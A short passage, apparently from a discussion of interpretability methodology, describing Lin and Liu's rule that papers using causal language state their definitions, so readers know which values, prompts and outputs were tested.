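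Lin and Liu apply their rule only to papers that use causal language. This is their answer to a related objection, that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science. Stating a definition is still useful under this rule, because a reader who sees only "this head has no effect" cannot tell which values, prompts and outputs the researchers tried.
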